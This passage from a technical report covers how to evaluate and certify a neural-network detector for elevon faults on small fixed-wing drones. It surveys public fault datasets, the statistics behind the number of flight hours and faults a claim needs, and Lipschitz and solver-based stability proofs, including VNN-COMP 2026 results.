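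The warped wing made the aircraft asymmetric, and Bronz and colleagues used this to help tell faults apart. That works on the aircraft they flew, but other drones of the same design may be warped differently or not at all. The researchers also acknowledge over-fitting, meaning that the classifier may have fitted peculiarities of the few available flights. The 95 per cent figure therefore shows that detection is feasible on a real small drone, but it is little evidence of how well detection would work across a fleet.

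Kumar and colleagues' network distinguished healthy from faulty flight with about 96 per cent accuracy, but was only about 56 per cent accurate when choosing among the conditions recorded on 21 and 23 July. Some of those errors would be harmless, such as confusing 50 with 60 per cent effectiveness on the same side. Confusing left with right could crash the drone, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are of each kind.

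They also drew samples at random and split them 70 to 30, so neighbouring readings from one flight could appear in both the training and test sets. Even the 96 per cent may therefore be too high for a new flight. A harder test using the same logs would be to train on data from 12 July, when the wind was below 2 metres per second, and test on data from 13 July, when the paper reports a wind speed of 8 metres per second.

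### Larger public collections

| Collection | Aircraft | Real recordings | Faults | Main gaps for an elevon detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAC logs | One fixed-wing drone, 0.75 kg | 11 logs | Partial loss of effectiveness, injected | Very few flights; no stuck surfaces reported |
| ALFA | One fixed-wing drone, 2 m wingspan | 47 sequences, about 79 minutes | 23 engine and 14 control-surface faults, injected | Separate ailerons and elevator; few faults of each type |
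| RflyMAD | Three quadcopters, 1.1 to 4.1 kg | 497 flights | 231 motor and 182 sensor faults, injected | No control surfaces |
| UAV-SEAD | Quadcopters | 1,396 logs, 52 hours | Natural; 47 flights with mechanical or electrical anomalies | No control surfaces; experts inferred the labels |

ALFA is the only fixed-wing dataset among the eleven that Kabaoglu and Sariel compared, although they did not include the ENAC logs. Keipour and colleagues recorded it near Pittsburgh, with a safety pilot who could take over and restore every control. They left out faults likely to destroy the aircraft, such as an elevator stuck fully down, so ALFA lacks some of the faults that leave the least time to react. It also contains only sudden failures and so omits gradual ones, such as a worn servomotor that may weaken over many flights.

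Anyone using ALFA should count its contents directly, because the totals in its paper are inconsistent. The summary gives 24 control-surface scenarios, but the table lists 14. The higher figure, which Kabaoglu and Sariel repeat, appears to include the ten sequences without a fault. The printed total for flight time after a fault is 777 seconds, but the rows add up to 903 seconds.

Le, Jin and colleagues (2023) assembled 5,629 cases in *RflyMAD*, but 5,132 of them are simulated. For the 497 real flights, they modified the autopilot software to weaken motor signals or corrupt sensor readings. Because crashes are expensive, the real flights include fewer severe faults than the simulations.

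UAV-SEAD contains no artificial faults, and natural ones are rare. In 52 hours of flight, experts marked less than 13 minutes of mechanical or electrical anomalies. A team can use any of these collections to compare methods, but none can replace flights of the team's own drone, with its own sensors and autopilot.

### Why small drones make this difficult

A team that waits for elevons to fail will collect few examples and may lose a drone each time. Injecting faults in software is safer and repeatable, but it reproduces only the movement of the control surface. A real servomotor with a stripped gear may stick, slip and stick again. The team should therefore include some physical faults, for example by fitting worn servomotors or loosening a linkage, and conduct those flights over empty ground.

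Cheap airframes also differ from unit to unit. A slightly twisted wing needs a constant elevon offset to fly straight, which can resemble a fault in the opposite direction. If the manufacturer wants approval for a whole production run, it should keep all data from at least one drone out of training and use it for testing. Several drones would be better, chosen to include the worst build quality the factory accepts.

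Wind causes a similar confusion, because a gust rolls the aircraft without a command. RflyMAD's simulated data labels wind as a fault, which may suit research on general health monitoring. An elevon detector trained on those labels would raise false alarms in gusts. The team should relabel such cases as healthy and record plenty of fault-free flight in real gusts and sharp turns.

If one elevon loses half its effectiveness, the autopilot compensates by commanding larger movements, and the roll rate may look almost normal. The fault then shows in the relation between command and response, so the example network receives both. That relation also depends on the autopilot's tuning. A later change to the autopilot's settings can therefore make old recordings unrepresentative, even if the network and the aircraft are unchanged.

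These effects help explain why results from simulation often don't carry over to flight. Baskaya and colleagues found healthy and faulty flights easy to separate in simulation, but their simulation had no autopilot correcting the aircraft's motion. They left it out to study one problem at a time.

Le and colleagues directly measured the gap between simulation and flight. They trained a network to detect a 15 per cent loss of thrust in one motor of a hovering quadcopter. They used equal numbers of healthy and faulty samples, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

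| Training data | Accuracy on real data |
|---|---|
| Software simulation only | 63% |
| Simulation with a real autopilot connected | 55.9% |
| Software simulation plus 40 real samples | 96% |
| Simulation with a real autopilot plus 40 real samples | 95.8% |

Connecting a real autopilot did not help by itself. The network trained on software simulation scored 97 per cent on data from the other simulator, so agreement between two simulators is weak evidence that either matches the aircraft. Adding 40 real samples raised the accuracy greatly, but Le and colleagues sampled at random and describe no separation by flight, so some of the gain could come from near-copies of the test data. The simulated data probably contributed too, since real samples alone gave accuracies from 45.7 to 100 per cent as their number grew from 40 to 360. A team that wants to use this shortcut should repeat the experiment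 with 40 samples from flights not used in the test.

### Recent neural detectors

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TGTV*, report the strongest recent result on ALFA, using a good test design that held out whole flights. Their detector combines several networks and examines a four-second window of flight every half second, using 48 measured or derived signals. It labelled 97.3 per cent of windows correctly and detected 90.2 per cent of the faulty ones.

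The first figure is less impressive than it looks because most of the ALFA data comes from healthy flight. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right over 80 per cent of the time. One of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared with theirs had 90.1 per cent accuracy but missed more than half of the faulty windows.

False alarms are the bigger problem. If the published scores describe one pooled set of windows, the detector flagged about 1.2 per cent of healthy windows, or nearly 90 an hour at two windows a second. Many would probably come in clusters, and filtering would remove others, but an autopilot could not act on the raw output. Wang and colleagues intend the system for reviewing flights afterwards, where a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time.

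The detector missed 9.8 per cent of faulty windows, which could mean that it catches every fault a little late or that it misses some faults entirely. The window score can also hide poor performance on a whole category of fault. ALFA's two elevator faults last 23 seconds in total, so missing both would lower the score by less than 3 percentage points. Keipour and colleagues proposed measures that are more useful here: the share of sequences classified correctly, and the average and maximum detection times. The maximum matters most for the example drone, because the backup controller has to take over before the aircraft is beyond recovery.

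A statistical test can detect faults better than a neural network when data are scarce. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) used recordings of a six-rotor drone, some with chipped propeller blades. The researchers trained each method on 17 flights, tested it on the eighteenth, and repeated this until every flight had been the test flight. A recurrent network performed worst, which the paper attributes to over-fitting on only about 800 windows. A statistical test that compares how well models of healthy and faulty drones explain the signals performed best, although the margins of error are wide with only 18 flights.

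Holding out one flight at a time for testing makes good use of a small dataset. However, each round trains a new network, so the average result measures the training method and not any single set of weights. An applicant needs separate flights to test the frozen network that will go on the drone, even if that network was trained specifically for stability.

### What the MLEAP project contributes

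EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval project, MLEAP, investigated how applicants could demonstrate these properties. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding, according to EASA. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the work. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists three technical tasks: assessing whether datasets are complete and representative, measuring how well a model generalises to new data, and verifying its robustness and stability.

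The example team can make only limited claims about completeness because of the unknown phenomena the project warns about. Counting flights within the seven operating parameters will not show that the team left out an eighth, such as propeller wear. The team can look for omissions by checking every false alarm and missed detection for a common cause that isn't on the list.

EASA's *MLEAP final report* (2024) reviews existing research on generalisation and robustness, evaluates aviation use cases and identifies some methods and tools. It also proposes a development pipeline that puts EASA's W-shaped process into practice. EASA used early findings in its concept paper and planned to use the final ones in its rulemaking and in WG-114. The findings are research results, not an accepted means of compliance. The public version of the report omits confidential details, which makes the work harder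 for outsiders to check. An applicant can use the report to help choose a method, but still has to justify the amount of test data.

### How many hours and faults a claim needs

Suppose false alarms occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per flight hour. The probability of seeing none in $N$ hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$. After $N$ hours without a false alarm, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

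$$e^{-\lambda N}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

To support a claim of no more than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the team needs 3,000 flight hours without one. Ten drones each flying two hours a day would take 150 days. A single false alarm during the test raises the requirement to about 4,740 hours.

For missed detections, let $m$ be the probability of missing a fault. If the detector catches all $n$ faults in a test, the team can claim a miss rate below $m$ with 95 per cent confidence when

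$$(1-m)^n\le 0.05$$

For $m = 0.01$, the team needs at least 299 faults if the detector misses none, and 473 if it misses one. Meeting the stricter limit of one miss in 2,200, which is based on the Minnesota group's estimated failure rate, would require about 6,600 faults with no misses.

The public collections fall well short of these numbers, even if a detector made no mistakes on them.

| Evidence, if the detector made no errors | 95% upper bound |
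|---|---|
| ALFA, 66 minutes of healthy flight | 2.7 false alarms per hour |
| UAV-SEAD, 38 hours of normal flight | One false alarm per 13 hours |
| ALFA, 14 control-surface faults | 19% of faults missed |
| ALFA, all 37 faults | 8% of faults missed |
| RflyMAD, 231 real motor faults | 1.3% of faults missed |

RflyMAD is the closest match, but motor faults on quadcopters are not evidence about elevon faults. Its thousands of simulated faults would easily satisfy the formula, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulator.

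Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and resemble service. An hour of flight gives the example detector 180,000 verdicts, but they overlap so heavily that nobody should count them as 180,000 trials. Nor are 299 faults independent if the team injects them all on one calm afternoon, in one drone, at the same angle. As a rough guide, if each flight contains $k$ faults and the results within a flight have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ faults are worth about

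$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With ten faults per flight and a correlation of 0.1 between detection results from the same flight, 299 faults provide only as much evidence as about 157 independent ones. Detecting all of them therefore supports only a claim that the miss rate is below about 1.9 per cent. The correlation can't be estimated from results with no misses, so the team has to justify the value it assumes or spread the faults over more flights.

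An overall bound on the miss rate can also hide higher miss rates in parts of the domain. If the team spreads 299 faults evenly over the nine combinations of bands for one pair of operating parameters, each combination contains about 33, and catching all 33 supports an upper bound of only about 9 per cent on the miss rate in that combination. The applicant should agree with the reviewer whether the 1 per cent limit applies to the whole domain or to each part of it, because applying it to each part would need about nine times as many faults.

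The team can replay stored healthy flights through each new version of the detector, provided that the developers never used those flights for tuning. Each replay is valid only up to the first alarm, because the drone would have flown differently after it.

Even so, flight testing alone cannot support the strictest claims. A manufacturer would need 300,000 flight hours without a false alarm firing the parachute to show that this happens less than $10^{-5}$ times per flight hour, the SAIL IV limit for all technical losses of control. A small manufacturer would instead have to limit what the detector can trigger, add an independent check, or prove mathematically that ordinary sensor errors cannot cause a false alarm.

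## Proving stability bounds for a trained network

A proof can cover sensor errors that never occurred in a test flight. For the example detector, the team wants to prove that no combination of errors within the sensor tolerances can change a verdict. It can calculate one number that limits how fast the network's scores can change anywhere, or it can use a solver to check the neighbourhood of each input separately. The single number takes little computation to use, but it overestimates how much the scores can change. The solver gives tighter bounds, but only around the inputs it has checked.

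### The Lipschitz constant

Let $f(x)$ be the network's raw scores, before the last layer squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the network if, for every input $x$ and every disturbance $\delta$,

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\le L\,\|\delta\|$$

Both lengths are Euclidean. If $L$ is 5, a disturbance of length 0.1 can move the scores by at most 0.5. Any larger $L$ also satisfies the inequality, so the aim is to prove it for the smallest $L$ possible.

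The simplest bound follows from looking at one layer, $\sigma(Wx+b)$, at a time. Adding the same offsets $b$ to two inputs leaves the difference between them unchanged. Multiplying by the weights $W$ lengthens that difference by at most the spectral norm $\|W\|$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of numbers. In the inner layers $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so never moves two numbers further apart. For the three layers of the example network, this gives

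$$L\le\|W_3\|\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|$$

A laptop can calculate this in well under a second. For much larger networks, the norms take a lot of computation, and *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* (Delattre, 2025) provides faster ways to compute them.

The product is usually too large, because it assumes that whatever one layer stretches most, the next layer also stretches most. A network with one input and two inner neurons is small enough to show this by hand:

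$$\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$$

The first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the second has weights 1 and 1. Each has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. But the network computes $|x|$, which never changes faster than $x$, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is twice as large as it needs to be because it allows both neurons to respond at once, when one is always off. In deeper networks, such errors can multiply from layer to layer.

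### Tighter bounds

Combettes and Pesquet derived better bounds by using more of what is known about $\sigma$. For two layers, the idea takes one line. ReLU is the average of two simple functions, $\text{ReLU}(u)=\tfrac12(u+|u|)$. The first half passes straight through, so the two weight matrices multiply each other before anyone takes a norm, and only the other half needs the pessimistic product:

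$$L\le\tfrac12\big(\|W_2W_1\|+\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\big)$$

In the small network, $W_2W_1=1-1=0$, so the bound is $\tfrac12(0+2)=1$, which is exact. The three-layer version averages four such products and takes almost no computation.

A sharper bound uses the fact that ReLU is separable, meaning that it acts on each neuron independently. Between any two inputs, each neuron multiplies the change it receives by some number from 0 to 1. If the diagonal matrices $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$ hold those numbers for the two inner layers, then

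$$L\le\max_{\Lambda_1,\Lambda_2}\|W_3\Lambda_2W_2\Lambda_1W_1\|$$

The maximum always occurs where every number is 0 or 1, so it is enough to try every pattern of neurons switched on and off. The small network has four patterns, and the largest result is again 1. The example detector has 48 inner neurons and therefore $2^{48}$ patterns, or about $2.8\times10^{14}$. Trying a million a second would take about nine years, and each extra neuron would double the time. Some programs search only the patterns that look promising. They may miss the worst one and return a number that is too low, so their result is an estimate rather than a proof.

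LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, avoids trying patterns. It uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation in which a solver adjusts a matrix subject to the condition that a certain expression never becomes negative. Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. If the number entering a neuron changes by $\Delta u$ and its output by $\Delta h$, then $\Delta h$ lies between zero and $\Delta u$, so

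$$\Delta h\,(\Delta u-\Delta h)\ge0$$

The solver looks for a non-negative weight for each neuron's inequality such that the weighted inequalities together imply the Lipschitz condition, with $L$ as small as possible. For the small network it would find the following identity, in which $\Delta y=\Delta h_1+\Delta h_2$ is the change in the output:

$$\Delta x^2-\Delta y^2=(\Delta x-\Delta h_1+\Delta h_2)^2+2\Delta h_1(\Delta x-\Delta h_1)+2\Delta h_2(-\Delta x-\Delta h_2)$$

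No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input, and $L=1$. A reader can confirm this by multiplying out the brackets. LipSDP weights are generally hard to find but much easier to check.

For the example detector, the matrix has 248 rows, one for each input and each inner neuron, which an ordinary computer can handle. The amount of computation rises steeply for wider networks. Giving all the neurons in a layer the same weight saves time but loosens the bound.

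The 2019 paper also claimed that the solver could tighten the bound further by adding terms that link pairs of neurons. The proof contained an error, and Pauli and colleagues published a counterexample in 2022. The error does not affect the version with one weight per neuron. An applicant who cites LipSDP should state which version produced the bound, because a bound from the faulty version could be too low.

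LipSDP works only with the Euclidean norm. *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Latorre Gomez, 2023) instead bounds the Lipschitz constant by polynomial optimisation. This method can handle the maximum norm, which suits sensor tolerances better, but the optimisation problem grows quickly with the accuracy required.

A team can check how loose the upper bound is by searching for pairs of inputs whose scores differ greatly relative to the distance between the inputs. The ratio of score difference to distance for any pair is a lower limit on the true Lipschitz constant. If the largest ratio found is 4.6 and LipSDP gives an upper bound of 5, a better method could lower that bound by at most 0.4.

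### The certified radius

Suppose the drone carries a simpler version of the detector that has two classes, healthy and faulty, and reports whichever has the higher raw score. The margin $M$ is the difference between the two scores. The reported class changes only if a disturbance reduces $M$ to zero.

Let the disturbance change the scores by $a$ and $b$. The Lipschitz condition limits the length of that pair, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\le L\|\delta\|$. The difference between the scores changes by at most $|a-b|$, which is largest when $a$ and $b$ are equal and opposite, and is then $\sqrt2$ times the length of the pair. The verdict therefore cannot change if $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|<M$. Rearranging gives the certified radius:

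$$r=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

With a margin of 2 and a constant of 5, the radius is $2/(1.414\times5)=0.283$ in the network's own units.

No better formula is possible without knowing more about the network. For example, a linear network with one input $x$ and scores $5x/\sqrt2$ and $-5x/\sqrt2$ has a Lipschitz constant of 5. Its margin is 2 at $x \approx 0.283$, and moving $x$ to zero takes the detector exactly to the point where the verdict changes. Shi-Garrier gives a condition, $M>L\varepsilon/2$ for disturbances shorter than $\varepsilon$, that would certify a radius of 0.8 for the same numbers, which is wrong because the verdict changes at a distance of 0.283. A safety case should therefore derive its formula rather than copy a published one.

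The full example detector compares each elevon's score with a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a raw score of zero. For each elevon, the radius is therefore the absolute value of the raw score divided by that output's constant, without the $\sqrt2$.

Once the team knows $L$, it can certify a new verdict with one subtraction and one division, which even the flight computer could do 50 times a second. Shi-Garrier describes networks that use this calculation to add a "not robust" class, which the network outputs whenever the margin is too small to guarantee the required radius. On a drone, this verdict could prompt the autopilot to wait for the next half second or make a small roll to expose a stuck surface. The team should count every real fault that ends in this class as missed, so that the class doesn't hide missed detections.

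### From the radius to a sensor specification

A sensor engineer needs to know how much error each reading may contain. If all $n$ inputs are wrong by the same amount $e$, the disturbance has length $e\sqrt n$, so a radius of $r$ allows an error of $e=r/\sqrt n$ in each input. For a detector with 18 inputs, a radius of 0.283 allows 0.067 per input. With the example drone's scaling, that is 6.7 degrees per second for a gyro reading, 1.3 m/s² for an accelerometer reading and 1.7 degrees for an elevon command. These limits are well above the respective tolerances of 2.75 degrees per second, 0.71 m/s² and 0.55 degrees.

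The example drone has 200 inputs, and the same radius allows only 0.02 each. That is 2 degrees per second, 0.4 m/s² and 0.5 degrees, all below the tolerances. A verdict with the same margin and constant would therefore pass in one detector and fail in the other. The full tolerances have a combined length of 0.42. To cover them, the team needs a margin of about 3.0 instead of 2, or a constant of about 3.4 instead of 5. Training can reduce the constant, for example by spectral normalisation, which caps the norm of each layer.

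The errors do not have to be equal. Any set of limits $e_i$ is acceptable as long as

$$\sum_i e_i^2<r^2$$

A designer can therefore compensate for a noisier gyro with a better accelerometer. The inequality also allows a single reading to be wrong by more than 0.067. If the other 17 are perfect, its error can be nearly the full 0.283.

This kind of specification is valid only for verdicts with a margin of at least 2. The team has to report what share of its test inputs reach that margin, separately for each kind of fault and operating condition. Faint faults usually have small margins, so it would be wrong to use a dataset's average margin in the formula.

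### Which sensors matter most

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole network is the same for all sensors, although the network may react strongly to one signal and barely to another. A partial Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity to a chosen group of inputs while the others stay fixed. The team computes it by keeping only that group's columns of $W_1$ and repeating the calculation.

With a partial constant for each group, the total change in the scores is at most the sum, over all groups, of the group's constant times the length of its disturbance. The constants below are invented but consistent with an overall constant of 5, and the disturbances are the example drone's full tolerances.

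| Signals | Partial constant | Largest disturbance | Largest change in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevon commands (50 numbers) | 4.8 | 0.156 | 0.75 |
| Gyros (75 numbers) | 1.5 | 0.238 | 0.36 |
| Accelerometers (75 numbers) | 0.6 | 0.307 | 0.18 |
| Total | | | 1.29 |

Multiplying by $\sqrt2$ gives a required margin of 1.82, so a verdict with a margin of 2 now passes, whereas the single constant gave a required margin of about 3.0. This detector is most sensitive to the commands, which have the smallest errors. If it had been most sensitive to the accelerometers, the team could have used the partial constants to decide which sensor to upgrade.

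The Lipschitz star presents these figures as a radar chart with one arm for each input or group of inputs. To plot each arm, the analyst gives its group a weight of 1 and all other inputs a weight $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, then calculates the resulting constant. At $\epsilon=1$, every arm has the same length, equal to the overall constant. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, each arm shrinks towards its group's partial constant, and the longer arms mark the inputs to which the network is more sensitive. The chart for the example detector should have eight arms, one per signal, because 200 arms would be unreadable and an engineer can replace a gyro but not one of its readings.

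Two inputs that are harmless separately can cause trouble together, so the team should also calculate constants for likely pairs, such as the roll gyro and an elevon command. A long arm is not in itself a defect, since a detector that ignored the elevon commands would have a very short arm for them and would be useless.

### Examining the neighbourhood of one input

A solver can work directly with the sensor tolerances. For a given input, these define a box in which each of the 200 numbers may move up or down by its own tolerance. The solver searches the box for a point where the network gives the wrong verdict. Solvers usually report "sat" when they find such a point, called a counterexample, and "unsat", the desired result, when they prove that none exists.

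**Exact solvers.** A common approach is mixed-integer programming, in which some variables may only be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the number $h$ entering a neuron lies between $l$ and $u$ throughout the box, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, then four inequalities describe its output $z$ exactly:

$$z\ge0,\quad z\ge h,\quad z\le u\,d,\quad z\le h-l(1-d),\qquad d\in\{0,1\}$$

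The solver then has a linear problem for each on/off pattern and can rule out many patterns together. Most neurons may never switch inside a small box, which removes them from the search. The method is sound, meaning it never reports a false proof, and complete, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

**Bound propagation** is a quicker method that calculates limits on each neuron's output and passes them from layer to layer. For the small network with $x$ between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so plain intervals limit the sum to 2, although the true maximum is 1. This limit is too high because intervals don't account for the connection between the two neurons, as the product of norms didn't. CROWN, a widely used method, keeps that connection by placing straight lines above and below each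 neuron's output. Here the upper lines are $(1+x)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which add up to exactly 1.

In a larger network, even linear bounds leave a gap between the computed limits and the network's true output range. If the limits are too loose to show whether the stability bound holds, the program can only report "unknown".

**Branch-and-bound** splits the problem and calculates new bounds for each part to close the gaps. Splitting the small network's range at $x=0$ fixes which neuron is on in each half, and plain intervals then give the right answer. With enough splits, the method becomes complete. The leading tools combine it with CROWN-style bounds and run thousands of parts in parallel on a graphics processor.

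**Randomised smoothing** works with any network structure, but it changes the detector. The smoothed detector runs the network on many copies of the input, each with added random noise of standard deviation $s$, and reports the most frequent verdict. For two classes, if the winning verdict has a probability of at least $p$, the certified radius is $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

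With $s=0.2$, $p$ must be at least 98.2 per cent to cover the 0.42 that the example drone needs. Showing this with 99.9 per cent confidence takes nearly 400 runs that all give the same verdict. The noise would equal 20 degrees per second on every gyro reading, over 60 times the real sensor noise, and an elevon detector could hardly work with that much. The certificate also covers only the smoothed detector, so the drone would have to do those 400 runs for every verdict in flight. Each certificate would still have up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the detector gives 180,000 verdicts an hour.

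An attack searches the box for the most harmful disturbance by following the slope of the network's scores. If it finds one that changes the verdict, the verdict is unstable, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on that disturbance. A failed attack does not prove that the verdict is stable. Running an attack first is a good way to discard unstable cases before starting a slow solver.

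| Method | What a positive result proves | Where it holds | What the lack of one means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | No disturbance shorter than the radius changes the verdict | Any input whose margin is known | The bound may be too loose, or the verdict may be unstable |
| Exact solver or branch-and-bound | No disturbance in the box changes the verdict | Only around the inputs examined | After a time-out, the case is open |
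| Bound propagation alone | The same | The same | "Unknown": the limits were too loose, or the verdict is unstable |
| Randomised smoothing | The smoothed detector keeps its verdict, with a stated confidence | Around each input sampled | The vote was too close, or there were too few runs |
| Attack | That the verdict is unstable | At the counterexample | Nobody has found a failure yet |

None of the solvers can cover the example detector's whole operational design domain. Splitting the range of each of its 200 input values in two would produce $2^{200}$ boxes. The solvers instead prove stability around each input on a list, so the team needs a separate statistical argument that the list represents the inputs the detector will see in flight.

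Aviation already has a place for such proofs. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that authorities consider formal methods viable for verifying software items, through DO-333/ED-216, a supplement to DO-178C/ED-12C. It also points out that a solver can check only properties that can be written as formulas, here linear ones. A solver can therefore check that the verdict doesn't change inside a given box, but not that the detector recognises a stuck elevon, because that property can't be written this way.

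### What current tools can handle

Research teams compare their verification tools in an annual competition, using common problems and equally priced hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

| Networks | Inputs | Problems | Time limit | Best result |
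|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice (ACAS Xu), 300 neurons | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds | Three tools settled all |
| Two-class sentence filter, 128 inner neurons | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | Two tools settled all |
| Image classifiers with millions of weights | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds | One tool settled 80% |

The sentence filter has about 4,000 weights and two classes, so it is the closest to the example detector in size and form. These results make exact checks of the example detector look practical, although the detector has more inputs and would need its own trial. They also suggest that Shi-Garrier's 2024 estimate is now too pessimistic for small boxes. It held that exact methods stop working beyond a few hundred neurons.

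*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It cites a comparison of tools for collision avoidance that found none was both complete and scalable. But the paper requires a network to agree with a reference table over the entire input space, which is a much larger task than checking the ten properties in the competition.

**Time-outs.** The competition gives no points for "unknown" or a time-out, and a reviewer should not count either as proof of stability. Suppose a team examines 10,000 faulty inputs. The solver proves 9,940 verdicts stable, finds counterexamples for 20 and runs out of time on 40. The proved share is 99.4 per cent, so the team has not met a requirement of 99.5 per cent, even though the true share could be as high as 99.8 per cent. A reviewer should check that the report has not left the 40 open cases out of the calculation, which would give 99.8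 per cent and a mistaken pass.

The cases a solver leaves open are unlikely to be a random sample, because it takes longest where the limits barely settle the result. There can also be many of them. One contributor to the competition ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems with image classifiers trained to be provably stable. The tool ran out of time on 5 per cent of all the problems and on 14 per cent of those for one network. The team can allow more time, try another tool or retrain the network, but it has to decide before the run how it will count any cases still open.

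If the example team examines 1,000 inputs in each of its 189 groups and the solver takes the full 20 seconds on every input, the run takes 44 days on one computer. The Lipschitz check takes a few seconds for all of them, so it makes sense to run it first and use the solver only on inputs whose margins are too small.

The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. The winner had one such result, while two otherwise capable tools had 86 and 54 on the sentence filter. The published counts do not separate false proofs from badly reported counterexamples. Only false proofs are dangerous, because a team can test any counterexample by running the network.

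An "unsat" result can also rest on different kinds of evidence. SobolBox reports "unsat" when its sampling finds no violation, which its developer says is not a sound proof. NNV uses a method with only probabilistic guarantees for some large networks. Vibecheck placed second in the competition with no penalties, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A competition ranking is not evidence of how carefully a tool was developed. A safety case should name the tool, its version and the method that produced each answer.

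### A remaining-life estimator and a structural model

The closest industrial precedent is ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a joint project of EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace that published its report in April 2023. EASA presents it as addressing the concept paper's objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model. The case study is a network that estimates a mechanical part's remaining useful life from a window of recent sensor readings. Its input resembles the elevon detector's, but its output is a number rather than a fault decision.

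Collins also gave the competition three networks of this kind, with 400 to 800 inputs each, and a set of problems, each with a property to prove or refute. Some properties limit how far the estimate may move when a few inputs change. Others require monotonicity, meaning that the estimate must move in the expected direction when an input shifts. A third group requires the estimate to stay within a given range whenever the inputs lie within given ranges. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to 17.

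The elevon team could also check monotonicity, meaning that the fault score should not fall if the drone rolls less in response to the same command. This would catch a kind of error that a stability check cannot. But the stability problems are less demanding than the example requirement. They let only 2 to 16 inputs (at most 4 per cent of the total) change, by 5 to 40 per cent, while sensor noise and delay affect all 200 inputs in the example at once. ForMuLA is good evidence that EASA is willing to discuss proofs of stability, but it does not make them an accepted means of compliance.

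Airbus obtained a less encouraging result on a network of nearly the same shape as the example. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, describes a surrogate model, a fast substitute for a slow engineering calculation, that predicts stresses in an aircraft structure from the loads on it. It has 216 inputs, two inner layers (165 neurons) and 81 outputs. The team tested it at 1,000 points, first with an attack, then with CROWN on the points where the attack found no instability, and finally with an exact solver on the few that CROWN could not resolve. The network was unstable at about 45 per cent of the points.

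The attack had already found every unstable point before the solver ran, and using the methods in this order saved a lot of computing time. The proof was still necessary, because the team could not know that the attack had missed nothing until the other two methods had proved the remaining points stable.

The low figure is partly due to the requirement, under which a point seems to fail if any one of the 81 stresses leaves its permitted band. Ducoffe reports that most outputs were stable while about 40 per cent caused problems. A detector with two scores has fewer ways to fail. The slides also give "stability accuracy" as about 40 per cent, which does not fit with 45 per cent of points being unstable, so neither number is reliable as a precise measurement. Even so, the result shows that a small, ordinary network can perform well enough to interest an aircraft maker and still be unstable at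 close to half of its test points.

### Time windows and recurrent networks

A steady bias shifts all 25 samples of a signal by the same amount, so treating the 200 inputs as independent is too pessimistic. To prove stability against bias alone, the team can sum the 25 columns of $W_1$ that belong to each signal. The resulting network has eight inputs, one for the bias of each signal, so the Lipschitz methods and the solvers run faster and give less pessimistic results. Noise and delay still need separate analysis.

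In flight, the detector checks one window after another. If the autopilot reacts only after three alarms in a row, the team wants to prove that no disturbance can cause three consecutive false alarms. Three successive windows span 27 readings, so the solver needs one problem with 216 numbers and three copies of the network. The tools' common file format could not express this until the 2026 version, which can describe properties that involve several networks.

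Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one reading to the next, are harder. In the simplest kind, the memory at time $t$ is $h_t=\sigma(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}+b)$. If each new reading contains an error of length at most $d$, then

$$\|\Delta h_t\|\le\|W\|\,d+\|U\|\,\|\Delta h_{t-1}\|$$

If $\|U\|$ is 0.9, old errors fade and the total never exceeds $10\,\|W\|\,d$. If it is 1.1, the bound on a single error grows 117-fold in 50 readings, or one second of flight, and soon becomes too large to be useful. Researchers often use more elaborate recurrent networks for fault detection. These networks multiply signals together inside each step, so this derivation does not apply to them.

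A solver can handle a recurrent network by unrolling it, which means treating a copy of the network at each time step as a layer. The proof then covers a fixed number of steps from a stated starting memory, while a 20-minute flight has 60,000 steps. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV all accept recurrent networks, but their overview of the competition's networks lists no recurrent ones, so there are no comparable results. This is a strong practical reason to choose a feedforward network with a fixed window, unless memory clearly improves detection.

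### Rounding errors in the proof

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but both the proof tool and the flight computer round their results. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) concludes from aviation practice that a method for safety-critical software must remain sound under floating-point rounding. Few developers of neural-network verification tools claim this soundness. PyRAT's developers claim it for calculations on a CPU, but the fastest tools rely on GPUs.

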